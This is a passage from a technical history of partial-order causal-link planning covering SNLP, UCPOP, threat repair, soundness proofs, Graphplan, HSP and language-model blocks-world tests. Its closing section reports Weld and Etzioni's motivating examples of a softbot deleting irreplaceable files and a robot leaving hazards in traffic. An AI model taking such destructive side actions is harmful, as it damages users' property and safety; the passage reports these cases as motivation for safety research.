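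Bindings let the planner postpone choosing objects, as in TWEAK. To get B onto C, it adds a step that moves B from x to C, and it binds x to the table when it later relies on B starting there. McAllester and Rosenblatt define their algorithm without variables and then add them by a general transformation called lifting, which can be checked separately. The steps below name their objects unless a variable matters.

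A causal link, written s –p→ w, consists of a supplier s, a fact p and a consumer w, the step that needs the fact. It commits the planner to keeping p true from the time s adds it until w begins. In *Planning for Contingencies*, a 1996 paper on a planner derived from UCPOP, Pryor and Collins describe links as protection intervals, which are close to Tate's holding periods and ranges. Tate allowed a fact to have several potential contributors, whereas SNLP and UCPOP give each precondition exactly one supplier.

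Two dummy steps let the planner treat the starting state and the goal like the effects and preconditions of any other step. The start step has no preconditions and adds every fact in the starting state. The finish step has no effects, and its preconditions are the goal. Every other step comes after the start and before the finish. A planning problem is therefore an unfinished plan with two steps, one ordering constraint and no causal links.

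A step t threatens the link s –p→ w if

1. t is neither s nor w,
2. t deletes p, and
3. the orderings allow t to fall between s and w.

The exception for w matters because many actions delete their own preconditions. Moving A onto B requires clear(B) and deletes it, but only after the step has begun, so the deletion cannot invalidate the step's own precondition.

### The algorithm

The planner begins with the two dummy steps and repeats the following:

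1. If every precondition has a causal link and no link has a threat, stop and return the plan.
2. Pick a precondition p that has no link yet. Call the step that needs it w.
3. Choose a supplier s for p. It can be the start, another step already in the plan that could come before w, or a new step. Record the link s –p→ w and order s before w. If s is new, its own preconditions now need links too.
4. Look for threats. Compare the new link with every step in the plan and, if s is new, compare s with every existing link.
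5. For each threat t, choose between demotion, which orders t before s, and promotion, which orders t after w. Neither may contradict the existing orderings.
6. If step 3 or step 5 leaves no option, go back to an earlier choice and try another option there. Otherwise return to step 1.

Demotion and promotion are two of the repairs Chapman derived from his criterion. When steps contain variables, the planner can also use a third repair, separation.

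The planner has to be able to go back on its choices in steps 3 and 5, but not on the one in step 2. Kvarnström (2019), in *The Partial Order Causal Link Search Space*, a set of lecture slides from Linköping University, explains the difference. The planner must deal with every precondition eventually, and putting one off doesn't create new ways of supporting it, because any step that might turn up later is available now as a new step. A supplier or an ordering, by contrast, can rule out something that the plan needs elsewhere. (The order in which the planner takes up preconditions can still make a large difference to its speed.)

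SNLP can support a precondition without deciding exactly when the action that supplies it will happen. A planner that works backwards from the end of a single sequence decides which action comes last when it chooses the next goal to work on, so it may have to try each goal in turn.

Kvarnström's main example is a shopping trip. Someone starts at home, has to buy a drill at the hardware store and milk and bananas at the supermarket, and must end up at home. Going to the hardware store deletes the fact "at home", which the finish step needs. This is not yet a threat, because only a link can be threatened and the planner has not yet chosen a step to supply "at home" to the finish. If the planner then chose the start as the supplier, the trip to the hardware store would threaten the new link. That trip cannot go before the start or after the finish, so the planner would have to go back and choose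 another supplier, a new step that travels home from the supermarket.

### The anomaly, link by link

In the Sussman anomaly, C is on A, and A and B are on the table. The finish step needs on(A, B) and on(B, C). The table shows one order in which the planner might take up the preconditions, assuming that it chooses the right supplier each time:

| Link | Supplier | Fact | Consumer | New threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
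| 1 | B onto C (new step) | on(B, C) | Finish | |
| 2 | Start | clear(B) | B onto C | |
| 3 | A onto B (new step) | on(A, B) | Finish | "A onto B" threatens link 2 |
| 4 | Start | clear(C) | B onto C | |
| 5 | Start | on(B, table) | B onto C | |
| 6 | Start | on(A, table) | A onto B | |
| 7 | Start | clear(B) | A onto B | |
| 8 | C to the table (new step) | clear(A) | A onto B | |
| 9 | Start | on(C, A) | C to the table | |
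| 10 | Start | clear(C) | C to the table | "B onto C" threatens link 10 |

When the planner adds "A onto B" for link 3, the plan contains two moves with no order between them. Moving A onto B deletes clear(B). Link 2 requires this fact to stay true from the start until B moves, and A could move during that time. Demotion would put "A onto B" before the start, but the planner has already ordered every move after the start, so this would create a cycle. Promotion puts "A onto B" after "B onto C", which is consistent with the existing orderings.

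The second threat appears with the last link. Moving C to the table requires C to be clear, which the start supplies. "B onto C" deletes clear(C), and nothing yet prevents B from moving first. The planner again cannot demote "B onto C", because no step can come before the start, so it promotes the step to after "C to the table".

The two promotions fix the order completely:

C to the table → B onto C → A onto B

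Link 8 already required C to move before A, which is consistent with this order. No link has a threat any more, and every precondition has a link, so the planner stops.

The three moves delete five facts, and only two of the deletions conflicted with a link. Each move deletes the fact giving its block's previous location, which no other move needs. The deletions of clear(B) and clear(C) conflicted with links because two different moves need each of those facts.

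If the planner chooses the same supplier for each precondition, it ends up with the same ten links and two promotions regardless of which precondition it works on first. It never has to decide which of the two goals to achieve first.

The planner has to backtrack if it chooses the wrong supplier for a link. For link 8, it could have cleared A by moving C onto B instead of to the table. This move deletes clear(B), which link 2 protects until B has moved, so it would have to come after "B onto C". But C can't move once B is on top of it, and link 1 requires B to stay there until the finish. The planner therefore goes back to link 8 and chooses the table.

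The register exchange that defeated STRIPS, swapping X = 1 and Y = 2 with Z to spare, follows the same pattern. Suppose that the planner supplies X = 2 with "copy Y into X" and Y = 1 with "copy X into Y", and takes the old values of both registers from the start. Each copy overwrites the value that the other needs, so each would have to come after the other. The planner has to go back, and it can then get the 1 for Y from Z with "copy Z into Y". Z has to receive it from X, which adds "copy X into Z". Two threats remain:

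| Step | Value it overwrites | Link it threatens | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy Y into X | X = 1 | Start to "copy X into Z" | Promote it after "copy X into Z" |
| Copy Z into Y | Y = 2 | Start to "copy Y into X" | Promote it after "copy Y into X" |

The result is the same three-step exchange that Waldinger's planner finds.

Penberthy and Weld ran UCPOP on the anomaly on an IBM workstation, where it took 0.69 seconds and considered 12 partial plans. The solution above takes ten rounds of the algorithm, so few of those plans could have been wrong turns.

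### Why SNLP also counts a second supplier as a threat

SNLP uses a broader definition of a threat than the one above. A step that could fall between the supplier and the consumer threatens the link if it deletes or adds the linked fact. Adding a fact that is already true does no harm to the plan, but the rule treats this as a threat to make the search systematic, which McAllester and Rosenblatt define as never examining the same plan or partial plan more than once.

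The delivery example, in which two drivers each open and later shut a gate that must be shut at the end of the day, shows how a planner can reach the same plan twice. Suppose all four steps are already in the plan. The planner must then choose which "shut" step will supply the finish with the fact that the gate is shut.

If the planner chooses driver 1's "shut", then driver 2's "open" is a threat. Promotion is impossible because nothing comes after the finish, so driver 2 must open the gate before driver 1 shuts it. If only deletions count as threats, no other ordering is needed. Under SNLP's definition, driver 2's "shut" is also a threat and must come before driver 1's too. If the planner chooses driver 2's "shut" instead, the drivers' roles are reversed.

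The two definitions divide the six possible sequences differently:

| | Only deletions are threats | Additions are threats too |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences allowed if driver 1's "shut" is the supplier | 5 | 3 |
| Sequences allowed if driver 2's "shut" is the supplier | 5 | 3 |
| Sequences allowed under both choices | 4 | 0 |

Both definitions of a threat cover all six sequences. If only deletions count as threats, four of the sequences come up twice. In one of these, both drivers open the gate, then driver 1 shuts it, then driver 2 shuts it. Either "shut" action can then be the supplier of the final condition that the gate is shut. Under SNLP's definition, the supplier has to be the last "shut" action.

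The same argument applies to any precondition. If no step between the supplier and the consumer may add or delete the fact, the supplier must be the last step before the consumer that affects the fact. A finished sequence has only one such step, so search branches that choose different suppliers cannot lead to the same sequence. The choice between demotion and promotion doesn't create duplicates either, because a step can't be both before the supplier and after the consumer.

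Duplicates waste the most work when the search fails, because a planner that can reach an unworkable combination of steps by four routes may reject it four times. Partial-order plans had already removed the duplicates that Warren disliked in WARPLAN, and SNLP's definition removes those that come from crediting the same effect to different steps.

Penberthy and Weld returned to the narrower definition in UCPOP without giving a reason. Their proofs do not need the wider one. In the gate example, the wider definition adds an ordering between the two "shut" steps that serves no purpose in the plan itself and reduces the sequences open to the drivers from five to three. Each additional threat also gives the planner another ordering to choose. By 1994 planning researchers widely regarded systematic search as theoretically interesting but not necessarily faster. Pryor and Collins say they believe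 their own planner, Cassandra, is sound and complete, but that it is not systematic.

The difference between the two definitions doesn't matter in the Sussman anomaly. No move adds a fact that another move already supplies to a step that needs it, so there are the same two threats under both definitions.

### Conditional effects

In STRIPS, TWEAK and SNLP, an action always has the same effects. The blocks world therefore needs two separate move actions, because putting a block on another block makes the lower one unclear, but putting it on the table leaves the table clear. A planner moving C off A must then decide at once whether C will go to the table or to another block, although either would clear A. With a conditional effect, one action is enough, because moving X onto Z can delete clear(Z) only when Z is not the table.

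UCPOP took its notation for such effects from ADL, the Action Description Language, which Ed Pednault had designed as a compromise between STRIPS and full first-order logic. Penberthy and Weld illustrate it with Pednault's briefcase:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Take x out | x is not the briefcase | x is not in the briefcase |
| Put x in | x and the briefcase are in the same place | x is in the briefcase |
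| Move the briefcase from m to n | The briefcase is at m, and m and n are different places | The briefcase is at n and not at m. For every z in the briefcase, z is at n and not at m |

Moving the briefcase also moves whatever is inside it. STRIPS notation would require a separate action for every possible set of contents, or 1,024 versions of "move the briefcase" for ten objects.

UCPOP's algorithm needs two changes to handle conditional effects. First, when the planner uses a conditional effect to supply a fact, the effect's condition becomes an extra precondition of that step. For example, if the planner moves a briefcase to bring the dictionary to the office, the dictionary has to be inside before the move. Second, the planner has a new way to remove threats.

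### Confrontation

A conditional effect that threatens a link does no damage if its condition is false when the step happens. The planner can therefore leave the step where it is and add the negation of the condition to the step's preconditions. This repair is called confrontation, a name in use by 1994. Penberthy and Weld listed it as a form of separation. Pryor (1996), in *Resolving Threats to Unsafe Links*, describes it as preventing an effect by ensuring that the context in which it occurs cannot hold.

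In Penberthy and Weld's example, a briefcase, a paycheck and a dictionary are all at home, and the paycheck is in the briefcase. The goal is to have the briefcase and the dictionary at the office and the paycheck at home. UCPOP proceeds as follows:

1. To get the briefcase to the office, it adds a step that moves it there from m, a place still to be decided.
2. The same step can supply "dictionary at the office", so UCPOP adds "dictionary in the briefcase" to the step's preconditions.
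3. The paycheck is already at home, so UCPOP links that fact from the start to the finish.
4. The move now threatens this link. If the briefcase leaves from home with the paycheck inside, the paycheck goes too.
5. Demotion would put the move before the start, and promotion would put it after the finish. Neither is possible, so UCPOP confronts the threat and adds "paycheck not in the briefcase" to the preconditions of the move.
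6. A new step, taking the paycheck out, supplies this fact.
7. Another new step, putting the dictionary in, supplies "dictionary in the briefcase". It needs the dictionary and the briefcase in the same place, and the start supplies both locations, so m becomes home.

In the finished plan someone takes out the paycheck and puts in the dictionary, in either order, and then moves the briefcase.

Requiring m to be somewhere other than home would also have removed the threat in step 4. But the briefcase would then have had to leave home on an earlier trip, which would have posed the same threat to the paycheck.

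Moving the briefcase moves everything in it, which gets the dictionary to its destination but threatens the goal of keeping the paycheck at home. UCPOP therefore adds a precondition only about the paycheck, that it not be in the briefcase. Requiring an empty briefcase would also have kept the dictionary at home.

Unlike demotion and promotion, which add an ordering constraint, confrontation adds a goal. The planner may need new steps to achieve that goal, and these can threaten other links. The goal also gets its own causal link. Any step that put the paycheck back in the briefcase after it was taken out and before the move would threaten that link, so in UCPOP a step can be a threat because it makes a fact true.

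Some conditions can't be confronted. If a causal link already supports "paycheck in the briefcase" as a precondition of the move, the move can't also require the paycheck to be out of the briefcase. UCPOP abandons such a plan as soon as it adds the contradictory precondition.

UCPOP adds enough preconditions and orderings to ensure that the paycheck ends up at home. It therefore never has to check whether this would happen in every sequence the plan allows, a test that Chapman had proved intractable for conditional effects.

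The same machinery covers statements about all objects of some type. If the goal is that every book is in the briefcase, UCPOP replaces it with one fact for each book, which is possible because the planner works with a fixed and finite set of objects. Penberthy and Weld used this in a harder version of the anomaly, without facts such as clear(B). "B is clear" becomes "for every x, x is not on B", which gives the planner many more preconditions to support. UCPOP took 1.81 seconds and 20 partial plans for this version. The Yale Stacking Problem, a variation by McDermott that he had called "almost impossible for a nonlinear planner", took 2.41 seconds and also 20 partial plans. Penberthy and Weld were surprised by the speed and attributed it largely to the simplicity of the classic test problems.

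### In what sense the algorithm is sound and complete

A planner is sound if every plan it returns is a solution. A partial-order plan is a solution if, in every sequence its orderings allow, each step's preconditions are true when the step is executed. The finish step's preconditions are the goal, so the goal is true at the end.

No sequence of steps allowed by a finished plan can go wrong, because of how a threat is defined. Suppose one did, and let w be the first step in it with a false precondition p. The planner doesn't stop until every precondition has a link, so p has a supplier s that comes before w. Since w is the first step to fail, s was carried out properly and made p true. Some step between s and w must then have deleted p. But such a step is a threat to the link, and the planner doesn't stop while a threat remains, so the finished plan can't allow it.

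The argument also works for a confronted step, which may stay between s and w. It comes before w, so its preconditions held, including the one that prevents its harmful effect. The argument does not depend on steps that add p, so UCPOP could drop that part of SNLP's definition and remain sound.

In their own proof, Penberthy and Weld show that at the start and after each round of the algorithm, the plan would be a solution if all the preconditions still waiting for support were satisfied. When the planner stops, no preconditions are waiting, so the plan is a solution.

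A planner is complete if it finds a solution whenever there is one. Penberthy and Weld prove the slightly stronger result that, for any sequence that solves the problem and has no unnecessary steps, some series of choices will lead UCPOP to a plan that allows that sequence, perhaps along with others.

They prove it by induction on the number of steps. The anomaly serves as an example:

1. Remove the first move, "C to the table", from the three-move solution. The other two moves solve an easier problem, in which all three blocks start on the table.
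2. Assume that UCPOP can solve the easier problem. In its plan, the start supplies six facts to the two moves, including clear(A).
3. Put the first move back. In the original problem the start does not supply clear(A), so that link now comes from "C to the table". The other five facts were true all along, and their links stay with the start.
4. Link the two preconditions of "C to the table" to the start.

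With the two links to the finish, this gives the same ten links as before. The argument works for solutions of any length. It also holds for SNLP's definition of a threat, because the planner can always choose the last step before w that adds p as the supplier, and then no step between the supplier and w adds or deletes p.

The completeness theorem assumes a planner that always guesses right. A real program has to search, and if it follows one line of choices as deep as it can, it may add steps forever without reaching a solution. Penberthy and Weld therefore used A* and IDA*, which return to shorter plans before going too deep into longer ones. Completeness doesn't limit how long the search takes, and if a problem has no solution, the program may run forever, as TWEAK could.

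Both theorems also depend on assumptions about the world. Penberthy and Weld list them:

- The planner knows the starting state completely.
- The set of objects is fixed and finite.
- Only the planned actions change anything, and their descriptions state every change.
- Each action has a predictable result.
- No action makes a fact both true and false.

Pollock, a philosopher at the University of Arizona, later objected to another assumption in SNLP and UCPOP, that the planner can always compute the threats. He argued that this may fail for an autonomous agent in a complex environment. When each action comes with a list of its effects, the planner only has to compare that list with the links to find threats. An agent that has to reason out the consequences of its actions may never finish doing so, and it could take a link to be safe because it hasn't yet worked out that some step breaks it.

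Even when every assumption holds, soundness covers only the facts that have links. Suppose the briefcase in Penberthy and Weld's example also contains the house keys, and the goal doesn't mention them. UCPOP returns the same plan, and the keys go to the office. The move deletes "keys at home", but no link protects that fact, so the move threatens nothing and the plan is a correct solution. If the goal did include "keys at home", UCPOP would add a link for that fact from the start step to the finish step, find that the move threatens it, and add a step that takes the keys out.

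## What goal protection cost, and how later planners handled conflicts

To protect causal links, SNLP has to find every threat and try each way of repairing it, and every ordering it adds limits where later steps can go. TWEAK avoids most of that work, but it may have to achieve the same fact twice. In the early 1990s, researchers began to measure which approach takes more work.

### Protecting against all, some or no threats

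Knoblock and Yang (1994), in *Evaluating the Trade-offs in Partial-Order Planning Algorithms*, compared three policies. They call a threat negative if a step deletes the linked fact and positive if a step adds it again.

| Planner | Negative threats | Positive threats |
|---|---|---|
| SNLP | Repairs all | Repairs all |
| NONLIN | Repairs all | Ignores |
| TWEAK | Repairs only those to the newest link, then discards the link | Ignores |

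They modified a single SNLP program to behave like the other two, so differences in coding could not distort the results. Before running anything, they estimated the search time as bᵈ × T, where b is the number of alternatives in each round of planning, d is the number of rounds needed to reach a solution, and T is the time per round. They broke the number of rounds down further:

d = f × N × P × t × v

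A solution with N steps and P preconditions per step has N × P preconditions. The planner works on a fraction f of them, visits each of those v times, and finds t threats per visit. SNLP and NONLIN visit every precondition once, so f and v are both 1, but SNLP finds more threats than NONLIN. TWEAK skips preconditions that already hold, which can push f well below 1. It does not protect the preconditions it has achieved, so v can rise above 1. Its rounds also take longer because it has to run Chapman's criterion.

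Positive threats therefore make SNLP's search deeper, and the size of the search grows exponentially with depth. They also help TWEAK, because a step that adds a needed fact leaves one fewer precondition to achieve. Negative threats force TWEAK to achieve facts again. Knoblock and Yang predicted that the ratio of negative to positive threats would decide which planner was fastest.

To test this, they invented a domain in which each goal takes two steps in sequence. Some steps had an extra effect that supplied a fact needed for another goal, and others had an extra effect that deleted such a fact. Across ten settings, the number of harmful interactions rose from 0 to 9 while the number of helpful ones fell from 9 to 0. Every planner attempted 20 random problems at each setting, with a limit of 120 seconds of processor time per problem.

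When helpful interactions dominated, TWEAK was by far the fastest. On most problems it worked on only 60 to 80 percent of the preconditions. When harmful interactions dominated, SNLP and NONLIN were much faster than TWEAK. NONLIN was never significantly better than SNLP, and wherever it beat SNLP it was far slower than TWEAK. SNLP's rule about positive threats looks pointless in a single plan, but it slowed SNLP little in the harmful settings because the extra orderings left fewer alternatives to search.

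Tests in this domain show that the ratio matters, but not what it is in real tasks. SNLP and NONLIN also ran out of time on some problems, so the measured depths understate how badly they did there. Kambhampati had run similar tests on a group of closely related domains, and NONLIN did much better than both SNLP and TWEAK in one of them. Knoblock and Yang reply that a fixed domain has a fixed ratio, and that choosing the right ratio can produce almost any ranking.

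SNLP counted positive threats to make its search systematic, so that it never generated the same plan twice. *A Comparison of the SNLP and TWEAK planning algorithms* concludes that avoiding duplicate plans does not by itself make SNLP more efficient than TWEAK. In *Planning as refinement search*, Kambhampati, Knoblock and Yang (1995) generalize the point. They argue that most design choices in partial-order planners trade the number of partial plans against the computation needed to refine each one.

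### When to repair a threat

SNLP and early versions of UCPOP repaired threats before linking any more preconditions. In 1993 Mark Peot and David Smith compared that habit with four ways of waiting:

| Policy | When the planner repairs a threat |
|---|---|
| SNLP's default | As soon as it appears |
| DSep | At once, unless a choice of objects could remove it, in which case at the end |
| DUnf | When at most one repair is still possible |
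| DRes | At the end, though it discards a plan as soon as some threat has no possible repair |
| DEnd | At the end, after every precondition has a link |

*Threat-Removal Strategies for Partial-Order Planning* illustrates the policies with a flat tire. The car has to stay up until the tire is removed, so lowering it is a threat. When the planner adds "lower the car", that step could apparently go before "jack up the car" or after "remove the tire". SNLP picks one order and keeps the other for backtracking. But the car must be up before it can be lowered, and once the planner links that precondition to the same jacking-up step, "lower the car" can only go after "remove the tire". A planner using DUnf waits until then to resolve the threat, so it doesn't have to choose between the two orders.

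Threats can also disappear when the planner chooses a value for a variable, and DSep exploits this. Suppose a step puts block D onto an undecided block x while a link protects clear(B). SNLP would immediately consider demotion, promotion and separation. If the planner later chooses C for x, the threat disappears and that work was unnecessary.

According to *Threat Preference and Delay*, Peot and Smith proved that DSep never produces a larger search than the default policy if the planner handles open preconditions newest first or oldest first. DUnf never produces a larger search than DRes or DEnd. Neither DSep nor DUnf is always better than the other. In their experiments, both policies cut the search significantly. The reduction was greater on harder problems, so on large enough problems they saved time as well as space.

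Later experiments suggested that choosing the right precondition to work on helped more than delaying threats. David Joslin and Martha Pollack proposed always working on the threat or open precondition with the fewest possible repairs. They also tested a version of UCPOP that used this rule for preconditions but still repaired every threat immediately. *Least-Cost Flaw Repair* reports that ordinary UCPOP and DUnf, neither of which chose preconditions this way, had the largest searches.

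Delaying the repair of a threat can even increase search. In the Tileworld, a simulated robot has to go to a tile, pick it up, then go to a hole and drop it in. Going to the hole makes "robot at the tile" false, which threatens the pickup. *The Tileworld Problems* explains that repairing this threat early puts the two trips in the correct order, and the policies that did so searched least. The policies that waited left the order open and explored more plans.

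### Threats that can safely wait

Smith and Peot went further in a second 1993 paper and asked whether a planner could know, before it starts, that some threats will never cause trouble. Their example is a machine shop, where the goal is to shape two objects and fasten them together:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Shape x | x is not fastened to anything | x is shaped; x is no longer drilled |
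| Drill x | x is not fastened to anything | x is drilled |
| Bolt x to y | x and y are drilled | x and y are fastened |
| Glue x to y | Neither is fastened to anything | x and y are fastened |

The analysis starts from the goal and builds a graph of every action that could supply it, every action that could supply those actions' preconditions, and so on. It then marks each action that could delete a precondition in the graph. Some of these threats can never cause a conflict. The start step comes before every other step, so it cannot undo anything. An action used only once does no harm by deleting its own precondition. Alternative actions, such as bolting and gluing, cannot interfere with each other if the plan contains only one of them.

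Four threats remain. Shaping destroys the holes that bolting needs in each of the two objects, and bolting or gluing too early makes shaping impossible. Doing the shaping before the drilling, bolting and gluing removes all four, so the planner can choose its actions without considering these threats and add the orderings at the end.

Smith and Peot prove that a planner can postpone a set of threats if, however it repairs the other threats, some orderings will still repair the ones in the set. Imposing the orderings from the outset would also be safe, but too strict. The shop would have to shape both objects before drilling either, when each object only needs to be shaped before it is drilled.

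Applying the rule in full takes a lot of computation, because deciding whether any set of orderings can repair a given set of threats is NP-complete. Smith and Peot therefore use a cruder test that runs in time proportional to the size of the graph. For every threat except one, they add both the demotion ordering and the promotion ordering wherever each is possible, although no real plan would contain both. If the remaining threat still has a repair under all those constraints, it will have one however the planner resolves the others.

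In preliminary trials the analysis took less than 10 percent of the planning time on nontrivial problems. The number of threats that could be postponed varied widely between domains. The method helped little when one use of an action may require another use of the same action, as in the blocks world, where clearing one block may require moving another that also has to be cleared. In 1994 Peot and Smith tried the time-consuming check during planning instead. Their policy DMin tests whether the planner could repair all the remaining threats together, leaving aside those that a choice of objects might remove, and drops the partial plan if it could not. DMin searched less than DSep or DUnf.

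### Serializable goals

All of these tests assumed partial ordering. Whether it helps depends on how the goals interact, which is usually described in terms introduced by Richard Korf. Goals are serializable if a planner can achieve them one after another, in some order, without undoing an earlier one. Not all goals are serializable. Korf (1985) observes that every known method for the 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube breaks parts of the solution that it has already completed. To handle such problems, his program learned macro-operators, which are fixed sequences of moves that disturb the finished parts but restore them by the end.

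Anthony Barrett and Daniel Weld divided serializable goals into two kinds. Trivially serializable goals can be solved in any order. Laboriously serializable goals can be solved in some order, but at least one in n of the possible orders may undo an earlier goal, where n is the number of goals. They noted that the same goals can be trivially serializable for one planner and laboriously serializable for another.

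One study compared a partial-order planner with two planners derived from it that kept their steps in a single sequence, one searching through plans and the other through states. In one artificial domain, a problem could have up to 15 goals. Action i needs the fact Iᵢ, adds the goal Gᵢ, and deletes Iᵢ₋₁, which the previous action needs, so the actions must run in numerical order.

A planner that keeps its actions in a single sequence may add action 3 to a plan that already contains action 1. Nothing yet prevents it from putting action 3 first. If it does, it gets stuck when it adds action 2, which has to come after action 1 and before action 3. A partial-order planner leaves actions 1 and 3 unordered. When it adds action 2, it finds two threats, each with one possible repair. With all 15 goals, there are about 1.3 trillion sequences, and only one works. The partial-order planner reaches it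 through 14 forced orderings.

The partial-order planner did significantly better in this domain, although the solution allows only one order. Its advantage comes from postponing decisions during the search. Results are less clear in domains with many solutions, and a planner that commits too little can do worse than one that keeps a single sequence. Steven Minton and his colleagues showed that a planner built on Chapman's criterion can generate so many overlapping plans that it searches more than a planner that always fixes the order.

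*A candidate set based analysis of subgoal interactions* (1996) notes that Korf had studied the space of states, while Barrett and Weld had studied the planner. The slide *Subgoal Interactions and Planner Selection* instead considers classes of plans, and calls two goals trivially serializable for a class if every plan in it for one goal can be extended to a plan for both. The Sussman anomaly fails this test for plans that grow only at the end, because a plan that starts with "B onto C" has to undo that move. A partial-order plan can begin with the same step, because "C to the table" can still be inserted before it. The slide recommends the most committed planner for which most problems remain trivially serializable, since committed plans take less computation to handle.

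### Graphplan: marking what cannot go together

In 1995 Avrim Blum and Merrick Furst presented Graphplan, which looks for conflicts before searching for a plan. It divides the plan into time steps, lists the actions that might be possible at each step and the facts that might be true afterwards, and marks pairs of actions or facts that exclude each other.

Two actions at the same time step exclude each other if one deletes a fact that the other needs or adds, or if a precondition of one excludes a precondition of the other. Two facts exclude each other if every way of getting one excludes every way of getting the other. Keeping a fact from the previous time step also counts as an action.

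For the anomaly the marks work out as follows:

| Time step | What becomes possible | What the marks rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C to the table, C onto B, B onto C | Moving B onto C deletes clear(C), which C's own moves need. So on(B, C) and clear(A) exclude each other |
| 2 | A onto B | This move needs clear(A), so B cannot already be on C. It also deletes clear(B), so B cannot move at the same time. The two goals exclude each other |
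| 3 | Both goals together | C can move at step 1 and B at step 2, so nothing excludes the pair |

Graphplan does not search for a plan of one or two time steps, because the marks already show that none exists. At step 3 it searches backwards from the goal and finds the moves in reverse order: A onto B, B onto C, and C to the table.

Graphplan gave each action an exact time, which is a stronger commitment than any partial-order planner or most single-sequence planners make. It was still fast because it could store and reuse information about conflicts at each time step.

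Its interference test also applies whether or not the plan uses the conflicting effects. An action that opens a gate and one that shuts it cannot share a time step even if nothing depends on the gate, whereas NONLIN would leave the two unordered.

By the first international planning competition in 1998, the field had moved away from causal-link planning. *The AIPS-98 Planning Competition* (Long, Kautz and colleagues, 2000) lists five teams and their planners, BLACKBOX, HSP, IPP, SGP and STAN. Four of these planners built on Graphplan's graph, and HSP searched through states. None was a causal-link planner, although Weld, who had co-written UCPOP, and Smith were on the SGP team.

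### Pretending that nothing gets undone

HSP (Heuristic Search Planner), by Blai Bonet and Héctor Geffner, went back to searching forward through states, as STRIPS had done, but with much better guidance. It estimates each state's distance to the goal by solving an easier version of the problem, in which actions have no delete lists. Whatever becomes true in this version stays true, so no action can clobber anything. The smallest number of actions that reaches the goal in the easier problem is called h⁺.

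At the start of the anomaly, moving C to the table adds clear(A). Moving B onto C adds on(B, C). Moving A onto B then adds on(A, B). That makes three actions, which is also the true distance. The estimate for other positions is sometimes too low:

| Position | Estimate h⁺ | True distance |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 |
| After C to the table | 2 | 2 |
| After C onto B | 3 | 3 |
| After B onto C | 3 | 4 |
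| After C to the table, then A onto B | 2 | 3 |

A planner that always moves to the position with the lowest estimate makes no wrong moves on the puzzle that linear planning failed to solve. It first moves C to the table. Moving B onto C then lowers the estimate to 1, and the third move, A onto B, finishes the tower.

The last two rows show what the estimate misses. With B on C and C on A, the planner has to take B off, move C, put B back and then put A on top. In the easier problem B never stops being on C, so the estimate leaves out putting it back. The estimate also ignores the order of the actions. The three actions it counts at the start include "B onto C" whether that move comes first or second, and only comparing the resulting states shows that it should not come first.

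For the register exchange, which swaps X = 1 and Y = 2, ignoring deletions gives an estimate of 2 steps, because the old 1 is still available for Y after Y is copied into X. The real answer is 3. Once the planner has actually copied Y into X, the goal is out of reach even when deletions are ignored, so the planner abandons that branch at once. But the correct first step, copying X into Z, leaves the estimate at 2, so a planner that relies on each step to lower the estimate gets no guidance. FF, which Jörg Hoffmann developed soon after HSP, handles such plateaus by searching more widely until it finds a state with a lower estimate.

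The estimate can also miss dead ends. If someone has one coin and wants two drinks that cost a coin each, the problem has no solution. In the easier problem, buying the first drink doesn't use up the coin, so the estimate is two purchases.

Computing h⁺ exactly is hard, so planners approximate it. HSP can add the costs of the individual goals, which for the anomaly are 2 for on(A, B) and 1 for on(B, C). This treats the goals as independent, as Sussman's linear assumption did, but here the assumption only affects which states the planner explores first. The search still applies every action's deletions, so a bad estimate can waste time or lengthen the plan but cannot produce a plan that fails.

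Lipovetzky, in *Structure and Inference in Classical Planning*, calls heuristic search the dominant approach. Planners also returned to solving goals one at a time. Lipovetzky and Geffner (2012), in *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, show that many standard domains are easy if the goal is a single fact. Their planner, which doesn't estimate distance to the goal, achieves one more goal fact at each stage. The facts achieved earlier must be true at the end of each stage, but the plan may undo them temporarily. On the Sussman anomaly, the planner moves B onto C in the first stage and needs four more moves in the second, for a total of five.

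### Where causal links remained

*Encodings based on Causal proofs* summarizes work from 1996 that expressed causal links in logic. Henry Kautz, Bart Selman and David McAllester, who had co-designed SNLP, turned a planning problem of a fixed length into one large logical formula and gave it to a general program for satisfying formulas. Some of the formula's clauses cover threats. If a link runs from one step to another and a third step deletes the linked fact, the clause requires the third step to come before the first or after the second. Demotion and promotion thus become two ways of making the clause true. For k steps and u facts, the number of link variables grows with k²u and the number of these clauses with k³u. For the anomaly, with five steps (counting start and finish) and 12 facts, that is about 300 variables and 1,500 clauses.

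Other researchers combined links with the new estimates. In 2001 XuanLong Nguyen and Kambhampati built RePOP, which ranks partial-order plans by distances taken from a planning graph. Håkan Younes and Reid Simmons entered VHPOP, a causal-link planner, in the 2002 competition. POPF, which Amanda Coles and her colleagues presented in 2010, searches forward but orders steps only where it must. For each fact it records which step last supplied it and which steps rely on it, and it places any new step that deletes the fact after them. It therefore always uses promotion instead of choosing between promotion and demotion. Links also remained useful where the reason for a step matters as much as the step, as in story-planning programs, which must give each character's actions a visible motive.

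### Block problems and language models

Researchers now also use the blocks world, the oldest test bed for classical planners, to test language models, which can write a plan from a description of the problem. In September 2024 Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Kambhampati gave OpenAI's o1-preview 600 problems with three to five blocks, and it solved 97.8 percent of them. When they replaced the words for blocks and moves with unrelated ones, it solved 52.8 percent of the same problems. Fast Downward, a heuristic search planner, solved every problem.

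In late 2025, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp tested DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 on harder problems, taken from several domains of a recent planning competition, including the blocks world. GPT-5 solved about as many tasks as LAMA, a planner that relies partly on estimates that ignore deletions. All three language models did worse when the names in the tasks were meaningless, though the drop was smaller than in tests of earlier models. Renaming does not change the problem for LAMA, which only checks whether symbols match.

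## Weld and Etzioni (1994): protecting conditions that are not goals

A causal link protects a fact only because the goal or a later step needs it. Two years after UCPOP, Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni at the University of Washington looked for a way to protect facts that a plan does not need. Their paper, *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (1994), begins with two examples. In the first, a construction robot that has to fill a pothole repairs the road but leaves its steamroller, lumps of tar and spilled oil in the traffic. In the second, a "softbot", or software robot, that has to bring disk use below 90 percent deletes irreplaceable LaTeX files without first copying them to tape.

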